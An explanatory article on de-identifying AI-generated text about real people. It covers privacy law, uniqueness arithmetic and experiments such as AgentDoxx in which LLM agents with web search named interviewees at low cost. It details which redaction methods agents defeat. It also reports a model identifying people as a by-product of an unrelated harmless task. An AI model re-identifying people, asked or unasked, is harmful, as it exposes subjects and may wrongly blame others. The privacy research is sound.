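# Can Generated Text About Real People Be Reliably De-identified?

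## What it means to de-identify a text about a person

De-identification means changing a text or other record so that readers cannot work out which real person it describes. Hospitals do it before sharing notes with researchers, many courts before publishing rulings, and social scientists before quoting the people they interview. Language models now produce a lot of text that needs the same care, because they summarise interviews, chats and medical visits in which people talk about their lives.

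The following paragraph is invented. It has the shape of a summary that a model might write from a research interview.

> Participant 12 (staff number 20417) is a veterinary nurse in her fifties. She lives in a fishing town in northern Norway and retrained after the cannery where she had worked for nineteen years burned down. She looks after a brother with Huntington's disease. On bad weeks, she said, she "asks the gulls and gets better answers".

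The text doesn't name the woman, but she is its subject, the real person it describes, who may or may not have written it. Her staff number is a direct identifier, a detail that identifies one person by itself, like a full name, an email address or a patient number. Most of the other details are quasi-identifiers, which many people share but which can single someone out in combination. There are many veterinary nurses, many people in their fifties, and more than one cannery has burned down, but very few people fit all of these details. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national privacy regulators sit, gives a simpler example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). On a certain street many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so the two details together identify that person.

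Whether a detail is a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier depends on the setting. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, points out in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that a surname may be enough to identify someone at work but not across a country where many people share it. Details about other people can also help identify the subject. The brother's illness narrows the search for his sister, and the EDPB counts attributes of relatives, groups and objects for this reason. The brother is also a subject of the text, although nobody interviewed him.

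An editor could treat the paragraph in several ways. In name masking, software finds names, places, dates and similar items, deletes or replaces them, and leaves the rest unchanged. Here it would remove the staff number and probably "northern Norway". Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with codes or invented names, though someone may still hold the key. "Participant 12" is a pseudonym if the research team keeps a list. Disguise changes or blurs details other than the name, for example by turning the cannery into a sawmill and the brother into a cousin. De-identification covers all of these, and re-identification is working out who the subject is despite them. "De-identification" describes an attempt, whereas "anonymous" in European law describes a result. The EDPB tells organisations not to call data "de-identified" if the people in it are still identifiable.

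### How generated text differs from a redacted document

Companies and research groups use models to summarise interviews, customer calls and users' chats. Clinics use them to draft notes from recorded consultations. Developers generate synthetic transcripts, which imitate real conversations so that nobody has to share the originals. Ordinary users ask models for anecdotes or short stories based on someone they know.

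A redacted document is the original with parts removed, so a checker can compare it with the source, see each deletion, and confirm that every remaining word was there before. Generated text does not line up with its source in this way, and the model chooses which details to keep. A five-line summary of an hour's interview leaves out nearly everything, which helps protect the subject's privacy, but the details that make a summary worth reading are often the ones that set a person apart. For example, a summary may well keep an interviewee's mention of a cannery fire and drop her views on the bus timetable.

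The model may also paraphrase quotations, which removes strings of words that somebody could search for but usually keeps the facts in the quotations. It may add details from its own knowledge. If its training data included news reports of the fire, it could name the town even if the subject never mentioned it or name masking had removed it from the transcript. Removing identifying details from the input therefore does not guarantee that the output has none. Invented details can instead lead readers to the wrong person.

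It is not obvious that a synthetic transcript is about anyone in particular. The EDPB offers a test for this that also works well outside the law. Let D be the original collection of data, D′ the same collection without any data about one man, John Smith, and A the process that turns a collection into an output. If a reader can infer some fact about Smith equally well from A(D) and A(D′), the inference relies on general knowledge about people. If the inference works only from A(D), the output contains information specific to him. A synthetic interview with a nurse whose cannery burned down would probably fail this test if only one real participant had talked about such a fire. Differential privacy quantifies the same comparison. It mathematically guarantees that an output would be almost as likely if any one person's data were changed, and a number called epsilon sets the strength of the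 guarantee (smaller is stronger).

### Facts, wording and prior knowledge

The simplest way to identify a person from a text is to match the facts it states, such as a job, a town and a fire, against outside information. Outside information is everything an attacker can use besides the text, including web pages, registers, personal acquaintance and a model's training data. Deleting or blurring facts defends against this matching.

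Stylometry identifies the writer of a text, who may not be its subject, from habits of wording, punctuation and structure. When a patient posts about her own illness on a forum, she is both writer and subject, so her style can identify her. In a clinical note the style is the doctor's, but identifying the doctor still helps an attacker, because the subject must be one of that doctor's patients. In a summary written by a model, most of the style is the model's, and only the quotations keep the subject's own. She may have made a remark like the one about the gulls before, to a local reporter or online.

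A reader or model with prior knowledge may recognise the story without any matching, and can then supply the name and whatever else the text left out. This can happen with very little text, even a statistic that has no style and hardly any facts to blur. The ICO gives the example of an employee who sees an absence statistic and realises that it refers to a colleague on long-term sick leave.

### Who is looking, and what they can look up

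A stranger with a search engine can use public sources. The ICO's list of obvious ones includes press archives, the electoral roll, the Land Registry, genealogy sites and social media. The fire is more useful to this attacker than the staff number, because newspapers report fires. The effort of searching used to protect people to some extent, but search agents now do much of that work. A search agent is a language model that can run web searches over several steps and reason about the results. The ICO's list already includes generative AI chatbots. The EDPB expects agentic AI to cut the time and cost of re-identification further, and AI more generally to speed up the gathering of public information from scattered sources.

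Friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues would hardly need to search, because they would know her from the brother and the gulls, and changing the town would not mislead them for long. But acquaintances often don't have the text. In one of the EDPB's worked examples, a research institute keeps a table of patient data under strong security. It concludes that people familiar with the patients' lives are extremely unlikely to receive the table, even after a leak, so it leaves them out of its assessment. That reasoning does not apply to a published summary or short story, which acquaintances can read.

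The third attacker holds a private register, as an employer, hospital, insurer or phone company does. The nurse's employer can identify the nurse from the staff number with one query. Without that number, the personnel files may still show which of the veterinary nurses used to work at a cannery. Police and intelligence agencies can often obtain such registers through legal powers, and criminals can often steal them. The EDPB lists all three among those an assessor may have to consider. Attackers can also pool what they have, and the EDPB counts means of identification that a recipient could hire someone else to use.

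### What "reliably" has to mean

Any text that keeps some detail about a person leaves some chance of recognition, so "reliably" has to mean keeping that chance below a threshold. Lawmakers and regulators have had to set one, because privacy law stops applying once a text is anonymous.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (quoted in Korff, 2025, *DPO Handbook*). To decide whether someone is identifiable, an assessor must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the data holder or another person, given objective factors such as cost and time (Recital 26, reproduced in DSGVO-Portal, *GDPR Recital 26*). In a reading adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says the chance of identification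 need not be zero but must be insignificant in reality. In its view, a person can be identified without being named, if an attacker can distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The means range from reading a document to running very complex analyses. The board cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, and it does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as equal to a legal ban.

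In EDPS v SRB, the EU's Court of Justice held that whether pseudonymised data is personal data can depend on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the auditing firm Deloitte, and several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them. According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court's press summary of its 4 September ruling, the comments related to the people who wrote them, because opinions are closely linked to the person who holds them. But pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the coding may prevent an outsider from identifying anyone. If it were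 always personal, the court reasoned in a passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the test of reasonably likely means would have no practical effect. The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people, which the court judged from the SRB's own position when it collected the comments.

The comments were free text, much like interview excerpts. But the SRB sent them to one firm, so the ruling is much less reassuring for anyone who publishes such text. According to the EDPB, if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the subject, the data is personal for the holder as well. The board also cites OC v Commission, an earlier case about a press release. Because the release was meant for journalists, the court had to judge identifiability from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, whose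 research skills exceed the average reader's.

The EU's definition of personal data has not changed in 2026, although the European Commission has proposed changing it. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would add that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the subject, and does not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could. This contradicts the EDPB's position on passing data along. Stalla-Bourdillon quotes the full wording in *Deja vu in data protection*. The member states rejected the change. Their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise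 privacy concerns* (2026) mentions new wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone counts as identifiable. Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position. On 17 November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned.

The UK has the same Recital 26 but applies it more concretely, through the motivated intruder test. The assessor imagines a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, has access to the internet, libraries and public documents, and will make enquiries or even advertise for people with knowledge. The data is anonymous if that intruder would probably fail and the risk is "sufficiently remote". For valuable data, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants assessors to imagine intruders with specialist equipment or a willingness to break the law. The guidance dates from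 28 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office adopted guidance on anonymisation techniques for data protection*, and the ICO has since put it under review because of a new data law.

In the United States, the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify health records. Safe Harbor is essentially a checklist of eighteen types of identifier to remove, including names, most places smaller than a state, dates more exact than a year, and record numbers. The hospital or insurer must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical training must conclude, and document, that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient from the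 information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. If the Norwegian nurse were an American patient, Safe Harbor would remove her staff number and her town, but her job, the fire and her brother's illness could well remain. This is the usual complaint about applying a checklist to free text.

UK and EU regulators distinguish a lucky guess from an identification. The ICO requires a degree of certainty that the information is about one person and not another, and a correct educated guess is not by itself a disclosure. The EDPB describes an attacker who infers salaries for a whole workforce, gets one right, and cannot tell which. That attack does not defeat anonymity, but one that succeeds with confidence against a single person does, because a collection is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected.

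Experimenters measure a re-identification attack by its precision, the share of its named guesses that are right, and its recall, the share of all subjects it names correctly. An attack that correctly names only one per cent of subjects is still serious if nearly all its guesses are right. An attack that offers a name for every text and is right once in a hundred gives its user very little information, unless the user can check the names.

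Anonymous data can become personal again, according to the EDPB, which expects the likelihood of re-identification to rise as techniques improve and more outside information appears. An organisation can reassess a file it still controls, but the ICO warns that a published text is almost impossible to take back.

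## Theory: how few details single a person out

Each true detail in a text shrinks the group of people it could describe. Information theorists measure the shrinkage in bits, where one bit cuts the group in half. A detail true of a fraction p of people carries −log2(p) bits, so a trait found in one person in eight carries three. Singling out one person among N takes log2(N) bits, which is about 28 for the United States. Narayanan and Shmatikov note in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019) that 33 bits are enough for the whole world.

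The same arithmetic gives the size of the anonymity set, k, which equals N times the share of people who fit every detail at once. Suppose a summary describes a teacher in a town of 50,000 who has twins and moved in recently. If 2% of residents are teachers, 1,000 people remain. If 1% of those have twins, ten remain, and if 10% of those moved in recently, k = 1. The details carry 5.6, 6.6 and 3.3 bits, and together provide the 15.6 bits needed to single out one person in a town of this size.

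That k is an average, so the town may by chance have a second such teacher. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give formulas for this. If each person has a probability p of fitting the text, the probability that nobody else in a population of N fits it is (1 − p)^(N−1). In the example that is only 37%. An attacker who picked at random among the teachers who fit would be right 63% of the time. One more independent detail that a tenth of people share, such as singing in a choir, would raise the attacker's success rate to 95%.

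The example also assumes a figure that nobody normally has, the share of newcomers among teachers with twins. An assessor usually knows only the share among all residents, say 10%, and multiplying town-wide shares treats the details as independent. If the town opened a school last year and hired its staff from elsewhere, so that 60% of the town's teachers are newcomers, then k is 6 and "newly arrived" adds less than one bit. If the schools have hired almost nobody for years and only 1% of teachers are newcomers, the average falls to 0.1, and the chance that the subject has no double rises to 90%.

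Such dependence is common in real populations. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a Chicago ZIP code (a US postal area) that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Fewer than twelve people there were under 65, as most Americans are, so an age that is common nationally stood out. Sweeney concludes that how common single details are does not, in general, predict how common their combinations are.

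### What the classic studies counted

Sweeney estimated from summaries of the 1990 census that 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million, were the only person with their ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The share was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county. The 87% figure is plausible given how much information the three details carry. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts them at 29.7 bits if they are independent, and singling out one person in the US population takes between 28 and 29 bits.

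*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) lowered the figure to 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the gap from the earlier figure, but suspected that it came partly from the 1990 tables, which gave ages within ZIP codes only in five-year bands. In Golle's calculation, n people share a sex, a birth year and a ZIP code. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the probability that nobody else in the group has the subject's birthday is (364/365)^(n−1). For the median American under 50, n is about 200, which gives 58%.

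Blurring the date of birth to just the year leaves only 0.2% of Americans unique and puts 90% of those under 50 in a group of at least 40 people with the same details. This is about the best blurring can do, because the attacker has only three facts.

Most records hold more than three facts. Rocher and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a 5% sample of census records from Massachusetts. The model accounts for dependence between details by combining how common each value is with the correlation between each pair of details. It estimates that 99.98% of the state's people are unique on 15 demographic details.

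The model also weakens a common defence of partial releases. If a hospital publishes the records of 1% of its patients, a matching record might belong to one of the other 99%, so a subject could plausibly deny that it is theirs. Rocher and colleagues trained the model on 1% samples to test whether it could still identify who was unique in the full population. When it rated someone more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 7% of the time. They then applied it to Sweeney's best-known case. In the 1990s she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and used it to find the state governor, William Weld, in supposedly anonymous hospital data. Based on ZIP code, birth date and sex alone, the match had a 77% chance of being right. If the record had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

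Film ratings can also single people out. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, imagined an attacker who knows a few films that someone rated and roughly when, as a colleague might. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even with two of the ratings wrong and dates up to 14 days off. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days singled out 68%. Their algorithm gives rare films more weight and returns a match only if the best candidate scores well above the second best. When they removed the right record from the data, the algorithm usually returned no match.

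This tolerance for error makes disguise less effective. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that the algorithm treats a record the publisher altered the same way as a fact the attacker misremembered. Changing the nurse's cannery to a sawmill makes only one detail wrong out of perhaps eight.

They also proved that the number of details an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. If a wrong record matches any given detail at most one time in ten, eight details leave less than a 1% chance of any false match among the Netflix records. A collection a thousand times larger would require three more details.

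Location data behaves much the same way. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. The figure varies with the data: *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* gives nearly 75% for phone users in Shenzhen. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in de-identifying health data, argued that uniqueness would fall to about 1% among some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this claim on the phone records of a million people. They estimate that four points would still single out 93% of 60 million people, although the lower bound they could prove is only 22%. They also show that El Emam's method always gives the lowest possible value, because it assumes that everyone who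 is not unique has exactly one match. Given 200,000 of their records, it predicted 30% uniqueness for the full million, but the real figure was about 70%. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, proposed a two-parameter model that uses results from a small experiment to forecast how well identification will work in a large population.

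### Unique is not identified

An attacker can name the subject of a unique record only by finding that person in a source that lists the same details next to a name, as Sweeney's voter list did. Sweeney's later test on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project gives an idea of how often this works. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 volunteers had supplied their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and Sweeney's team named 241 of them, or 42%, from voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct.

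El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, made the most detailed case that uniqueness overstates the risk of re-identification. They found fourteen published attacks that had re-identified people. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of records, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 48%. But in twelve of these attacks, the publisher had not de-identified the data to any recognised standard. Only one attack was on health data that met such a standard, HIPAA's Safe Harbor, and it correctly re-identified 2 people out of 15,000, or 0.013%.

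The reviewers called the evidence insufficient to judge de-identification. Failed attacks are less interesting to publish, and malicious attackers don't publish their successes, so the average could be too high or too low. The reviewers also had a stake in the answer, since El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics and all four consulted on de-identification, as they disclosed in *Correction* (2015).

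Later reviews have not filled the gap. *Re-identification attacks* (Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary, 2016) reviewed 55 papers and found that 72.7% of successful attacks had taken place since 2009 and that most combined several datasets. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to November 2024 and still found very few described attempts to re-identify patient data. The reassuring 0.013% is even less informative for text because, as *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* points out, none of the six health-data attacks that El Emam and colleagues found involved clinical text.

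The objection also assumed that finding a linking source takes a lot of work, but search agents can do it cheaply. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, paid $1 to $4 per online profile their agent investigated. They argue that LLMs use the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, and that pseudonymous users had been relying on the cost of hiring one.

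Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether AI agents could name 43 consenting people in Switzerland from simulated location traces. Each trace covered three weeks of phone locations around the person's real home and, if they had one, workplace, plus invented leisure stops. The assumed attacker has bought the trace from a data broker and can use only freely available web sources, without fake profiles or other deception. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, named 19 people and were right about 18, for a precision of 95% and a recall of 42%. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. In 2007, Krumm tried to name 172 drivers from GPS traces and succeeded with about 5%.

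Part of the objection holds up in this test. Thees and colleagues had searched the web themselves and found that public sources were enough to name 25 of the 43 people. The agents found 18 of these 25. For 16 others, public sources were not enough to identify even a household, and in 14 of those cases the agents stopped without offering a name. These people's traces were probably no less distinctive than the others', but nothing online connected them to a name. People listed in a public residential register were easier to find. The sample is small, Thees and colleagues ran each case only once, and other countries may not have registers as useful as the Swiss ones.

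Agents also outperform older matching methods on the same data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that agents reconstructed 79.2% of identities in a rerun of the Netflix attack with very sparse clues, against 56.0% for the classical algorithm. In a separate controlled test, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though the task was harmless as worded and did not ask for an identity. Risk assessments often rely on most readers having no motive to re-identify anyone, which is less reassuring if an agent can do it as a by-product of another task.

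### Why free text is harder than a table

The standard defence for tables is k-anonymity. The publisher decides which columns an outsider could know, called quasi-identifiers, then coarsens or deletes values until every combination in those columns occurs in at least k records. Free text has no set list of quasi-identifiers and no built-in way to count how many people share them. Even for film ratings, Narayanan and Shmatikov found that it was impossible to say in advance which details an attacker might know, since these can differ from one subject to the next. In an interview, anything the subject mentions could be the detail that someone recognises. An editor can also only guess at k, because no census counts, for example, veterinary nurses who used to work in a cannery, although some researchers now use language models to estimate it.

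Removing the strangest detail may not help much. In data on purchases and film ratings, each unpopular item is rare, but there are so many of them that together they make up most of the entries. People's accounts of their lives probably follow the same pattern. With the cannery removed, the nurse's paragraph still has her brother's illness, her late change of career and her remark about the gulls.

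Outside information also keeps growing after a text is published. An editor can check a summary against everything online on the day of publication and find no match, but k drops when a newspaper later interviews former cannery workers for the tenth anniversary of the fire. Narayanan and Shmatikov describe a related harm, in which an attacker who has linked a record to a name can also identify the person behind any later pseudonymous account that repeats something distinctive from that record.

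Separate releases can also undo each other's protection. Suppose a research summary describes a teacher with twins in the town of 50,000, which leaves ten candidates. A parents' newsletter quotes a newly arrived parent of twins, without mentioning a job. If 1% of residents have twins and 10% of those are newcomers, that leaves fifty candidates. Each publisher could truthfully say that k is at least ten. But a reader who realises that both texts are about the same person, perhaps because they contain the same quotation, can intersect the two groups, leaving one teacher. Neither publisher could have prevented this by checking only its own text.

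### What differential privacy can promise for a text

Differential privacy avoids both problems because its guarantee does not depend on what the attacker knows now or learns later. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that John Smith's data is in a collection. With an epsilon of 1, seeing the output can raise this to at most 2.7%. With an epsilon of 16, the factor e^ε is almost nine million, so the formula no longer rules out near-certainty. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) write that scholars usually accept an epsilon of about 1, and they call Apple's use of 16 per day "differential privacy theater". Epsilons also add up across releases, so two releases with an epsilon of 1 each are together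 no worse than one with an epsilon of 2. K-anonymity gives no such assurance about combined releases.

The guarantee suits outputs that draw on many people. A statistician publishing the number of teachers in the town can add a small random number to the count, which hides the presence of any one teacher and hardly changes the total. But a summary of a single interview draws on only one person. If D is the nurse's interview, D′ could be a bus driver's, and the procedure would have to produce any given summary with almost the same probability from either, so the summary could reveal almost nothing about the nurse.

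One way around this is to protect each word instead of each person. A program randomly replaces words, favoring similar ones, and the guarantee covers each replacement separately. By the addition rule, 200 words with an epsilon of 5 each give a total of 1,000, which is too loose a bound to guarantee the person any useful protection. Only experiments can show how much protection the rewriting gives. Even if the program replaces one mention of the fire, other words may still reveal it, since an interviewee who lost her job to the fire will probably mention it more than once.

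Developers can instead train a text generator on many interviews under differential privacy and publish synthetic ones. With a strong guarantee, the output mostly reflects what many participants have in common, so a fire that only one of them mentioned should drop out. This can protect people well, but the synthetic interviews cannot replace a summary of what one person said. Developers also have to decide what counts as one person's data. If the nurse, her brother's doctor and a neighbour each discuss her brother in an interview, a guarantee calculated per document protects him only at three times the stated epsilon.

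## Controlled experiments: removing names from text about known people

To measure an attacker's precision and recall, an experimenter has to know who each text is about. Properly de-identified text does not include this information, and publishing it would undo the protection. If an attacker suggests a plausible name for a real anonymous interviewee, outsiders can usually check only whether the name fits the public record, and they cannot count the people the attacker missed. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* gives a reason for building artificial tests, which is that realistic anonymised material with known identities is scarce and risky to release. Some researchers hide the names of people who are already public, or have a model write new text about them. Others invent people whose details follow census statistics.

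Early benchmarks mostly did not test whether people could still be identified. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) had annotators read 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and mark every detail that an editor should mask to protect the person concerned. A tool scores well if it masks what the annotators marked, even if a reader could still work out who the person is.

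In *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could be identified from the opening text of their Wikipedia biographies. They trained neural networks to match each text to the right fact box among 728,321. With every named entity deleted from the text, the networks still found the right person 79.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for an ordinary word-matching search. Deleting every word that also appeared in the person's fact box reduced the word search to zero, but the networks still identified 31.9%. To get below 1%, Morris and colleagues had to mask 43.5% of the words.

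Language models made this kind of attack possible without special training. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and had human labellers infer eight details about each writer, such as age, location and income. The best of nine models matched the labellers' answer about 85% of the time on its first guess and 95% within three, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labelling. The models could still infer many details after anonymisation software had cleaned the posts. However, they inferred attributes rather than names, and no Reddit user had confirmed the labels.

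### AgentDoxx: 822 interviews based on real people

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) is the most direct test of whether attackers can name the subject of a generated text. It took its subjects from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are and answer questions from the public. It kept 822 people whose posts linked to at least one working web page with usable information. A language model listed facts about each person from those pages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview in which the person talks about using AI at work. The eight core questions came from real interviews that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released.

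The model had instructions to state the person's occupation accurately, to describe employers and publications without naming them, and to include other facts only where they sounded natural. About half of the listed facts appeared in the interviews, 30.8% stated outright and 21.6% indirectly. Two other models checked every interview for exposed identifiers and factual mistakes, and people reviewed whatever either model flagged. The reviewers removed all personal names. They also deleted a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there, so some organisation names remained.

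To see whether the generated interviews were realistic, Wen and Li asked 30 people to judge ten interviews each, half of them real. The judges were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance, and judged about 70% of both the real and the generated interviews to be real.

The attackers were 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, and all had instructions to identify the interviewee. Eleven could search the web up to ten times per interview, and the other four were models from that group running without search. The software removed r/IAmA pages from the search results, so no attacker could simply find the original post. An answer counted as correct if any of the names offered matched the interviewee's, allowing for nicknames and misspellings. This rule would accept "Michael Bauer" for "Michael Brown", though wrong guesses that close are probably rare.

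The five best configurations each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the 822 people. They were Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at a high reasoning setting, and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without the developers' safeguards. In total, 506 people (62%) were identified by at least one configuration. The five averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview, but taking longer did not reliably lead to more identifications. GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning turned off took 13 seconds and still identified 38.9%.

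Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest. Counting only names the attackers were confident of, the average configuration identified 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. Wen and Li's explanation is that a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a whole cast. But the actors' interviews also contained only 25% of their listed facts, compared with 44% for journalists, so part of the gap may come from how GPT-5.4-mini wrote the interviews.

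### Search and memory

Search improved precision and recall for all four models that Wen and Li ran with and without it. Without search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified 15% to 28% of the subjects from their training data alone. GPT-4.1 Mini, which does no extended reasoning, identified 2.8%.

When Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash could search the web, they often did so only to confirm a name they had already guessed. In 22.4% of all interviews, Kimi K3 identified the right person after searching for the name before any result had shown it. In another 19.1%, it identified the right person after the name first appeared in the results. When Wen and Li turned search off, Kimi K3 still named 81% of the people in the first group but only 25% of those in the second. Removing the relevant pages from the web would therefore leave about half of these two models' successes intact.

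The figures for memory may be inflated because the subjects had posted publicly on r/IAmA. Hiding the forum from search results does not remove it from a model's training data. Someone who has never invited questions from strangers online would probably be harder for a model to name from memory.

Attackers that relied on search struggled mainly to find the right page. When the subject's name appeared anywhere in the results, they identified the person in 91.2% of cases, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53.3% of the interviews.

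### Further editing

Wen and Li then edited 143 of the interviews in several ways and ran 12 of the configurations on each version. To choose the sample, they grouped interviews by how many of the 12 had identified the subject, from one to twelve, and drew at random from each group. This excluded anyone whom all 12 had missed, which is the main reason the average attacker identified 75.1% of the sample before any further editing. The sample also leans towards easy cases, even among subjects who had been identified. GPT-5.6 Terra at the high setting had found 48.1% of all the subjects, or about 78% of the 506 that any attacker found, but it found 95.1% of the sample. The results are useful for comparing edits, but they overstate how often an attacker would succeed on the whole collection.

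| Edit | Characters changed | Mean accuracy, 12 attackers | Best single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Name masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Name masking, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrasing learned identifying passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Deleting learned identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Swapping in false details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

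The mean includes some weak attackers, such as GPT-4.1 Mini without search, which identified only 11.2% of the sample even from the unedited text. A real attacker can choose the strongest model available, so the last column is a better guide to the risk.

Wen and Li masked names with Presidio, Microsoft's free masking software. It changed 0.42% of the characters, or one or two place names in an interview with some 800 words of answers, because personal names and most organisation names had been removed before the experiment began. The remaining text was ordinary phrasing, but speakers may still identify themselves without proper nouns by describing a role, a project and how long it lasted.

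Wen and Li report that after name masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the sample. Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%, so the twelve attackers together may well have succeeded on more people than that. Some of the drop in the mean from 75.1% to 62.0% may be due to chance. The 75.1% appears to come from the same runs that Wen and Li used to pick the sample, and agents search differently each time, so a second attempt on the unedited text would probably have scored a little lower too.

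Having a model paraphrase the masked interviews lowered the mean to 45.9%. Paraphrasing removes distinctive phrases but keeps the biographical details, and the strongest attackers still identified about two-thirds of the subjects.

Wen and Li also tried to learn from the attacks which words identify people. A model read each interview together with the facts about the subject, the attackers' searches and some of their reasoning, and marked the passages containing the combinations of details that identified the subject. Wen and Li then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to mark such passages, excluding the 143 test interviews from its training. Deleting the passages it marked lowered the attackers' mean accuracy to 35.1%, but removed six times as much text as name masking did. Paraphrasing those passages instead left the mean at 48.4%. The small model was trained on attacks by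 the same attackers used in the test, so its protection against new ones is unknown.

In the last edit, a disguise, a model received a list of true facts about the subject and replaced those facts in the interview with plausible false ones of the same type. This produced the lowest mean, 34.2%, and stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews, though at least one still succeeded on the other 99. Sometimes the editing model changed a fact in one passage and missed it in another. Several of the reasoning models noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors, and kept the candidate who fitted the other details, much as the Netflix attack tolerated wrong ratings. The editing model also had a list of what the web contains about the subject, which editors of real interviews rarely have. The edited interview also contains false facts, which may matter to a researcher who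 wants to use it.

False details can also direct suspicion at someone else. If an editor moves the nurse to another town that has a veterinary nurse in her fifties, readers may think she is the person described. Attackers sometimes named the wrong person even when the text contained no false details. When the right name was in the search results and the attacker still chose wrongly, it named a specific other person 81.6% of the time. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of the names offered were right, though the share was 89% to 97% among names the models marked as high-confidence. If an interviewee criticised an employer or admitted to leaving most of the work to AI, the person wrongly named would be blamed for it. Experiments that report only how often attackers found the right person do not measure this harm.

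### RAT-Bench: risk measured against a population

AgentDoxx can only include people with web pages. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by adding invented names and other direct identifiers to US census records. They chose 100 records that an attacker could match to the right person with more than 90% probability using five quasi-identifiers, such as date of birth, state and occupation. GPT-4.1 then wrote a medical consultation, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript containing those details. In most tests, it also included one direct identifier, such as a phone number.

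After a tool has edited the text, GPT-4.1 acts as the attacker and tries to recover the details. The subject counts as re-identified if the attacker recovers either the direct identifier or quasi-identifiers that would give more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population. Krčo and colleagues calculate that chance with the method of Rocher and colleagues. The threshold corresponds to the common rule that an anonymity set should contain at least five people.

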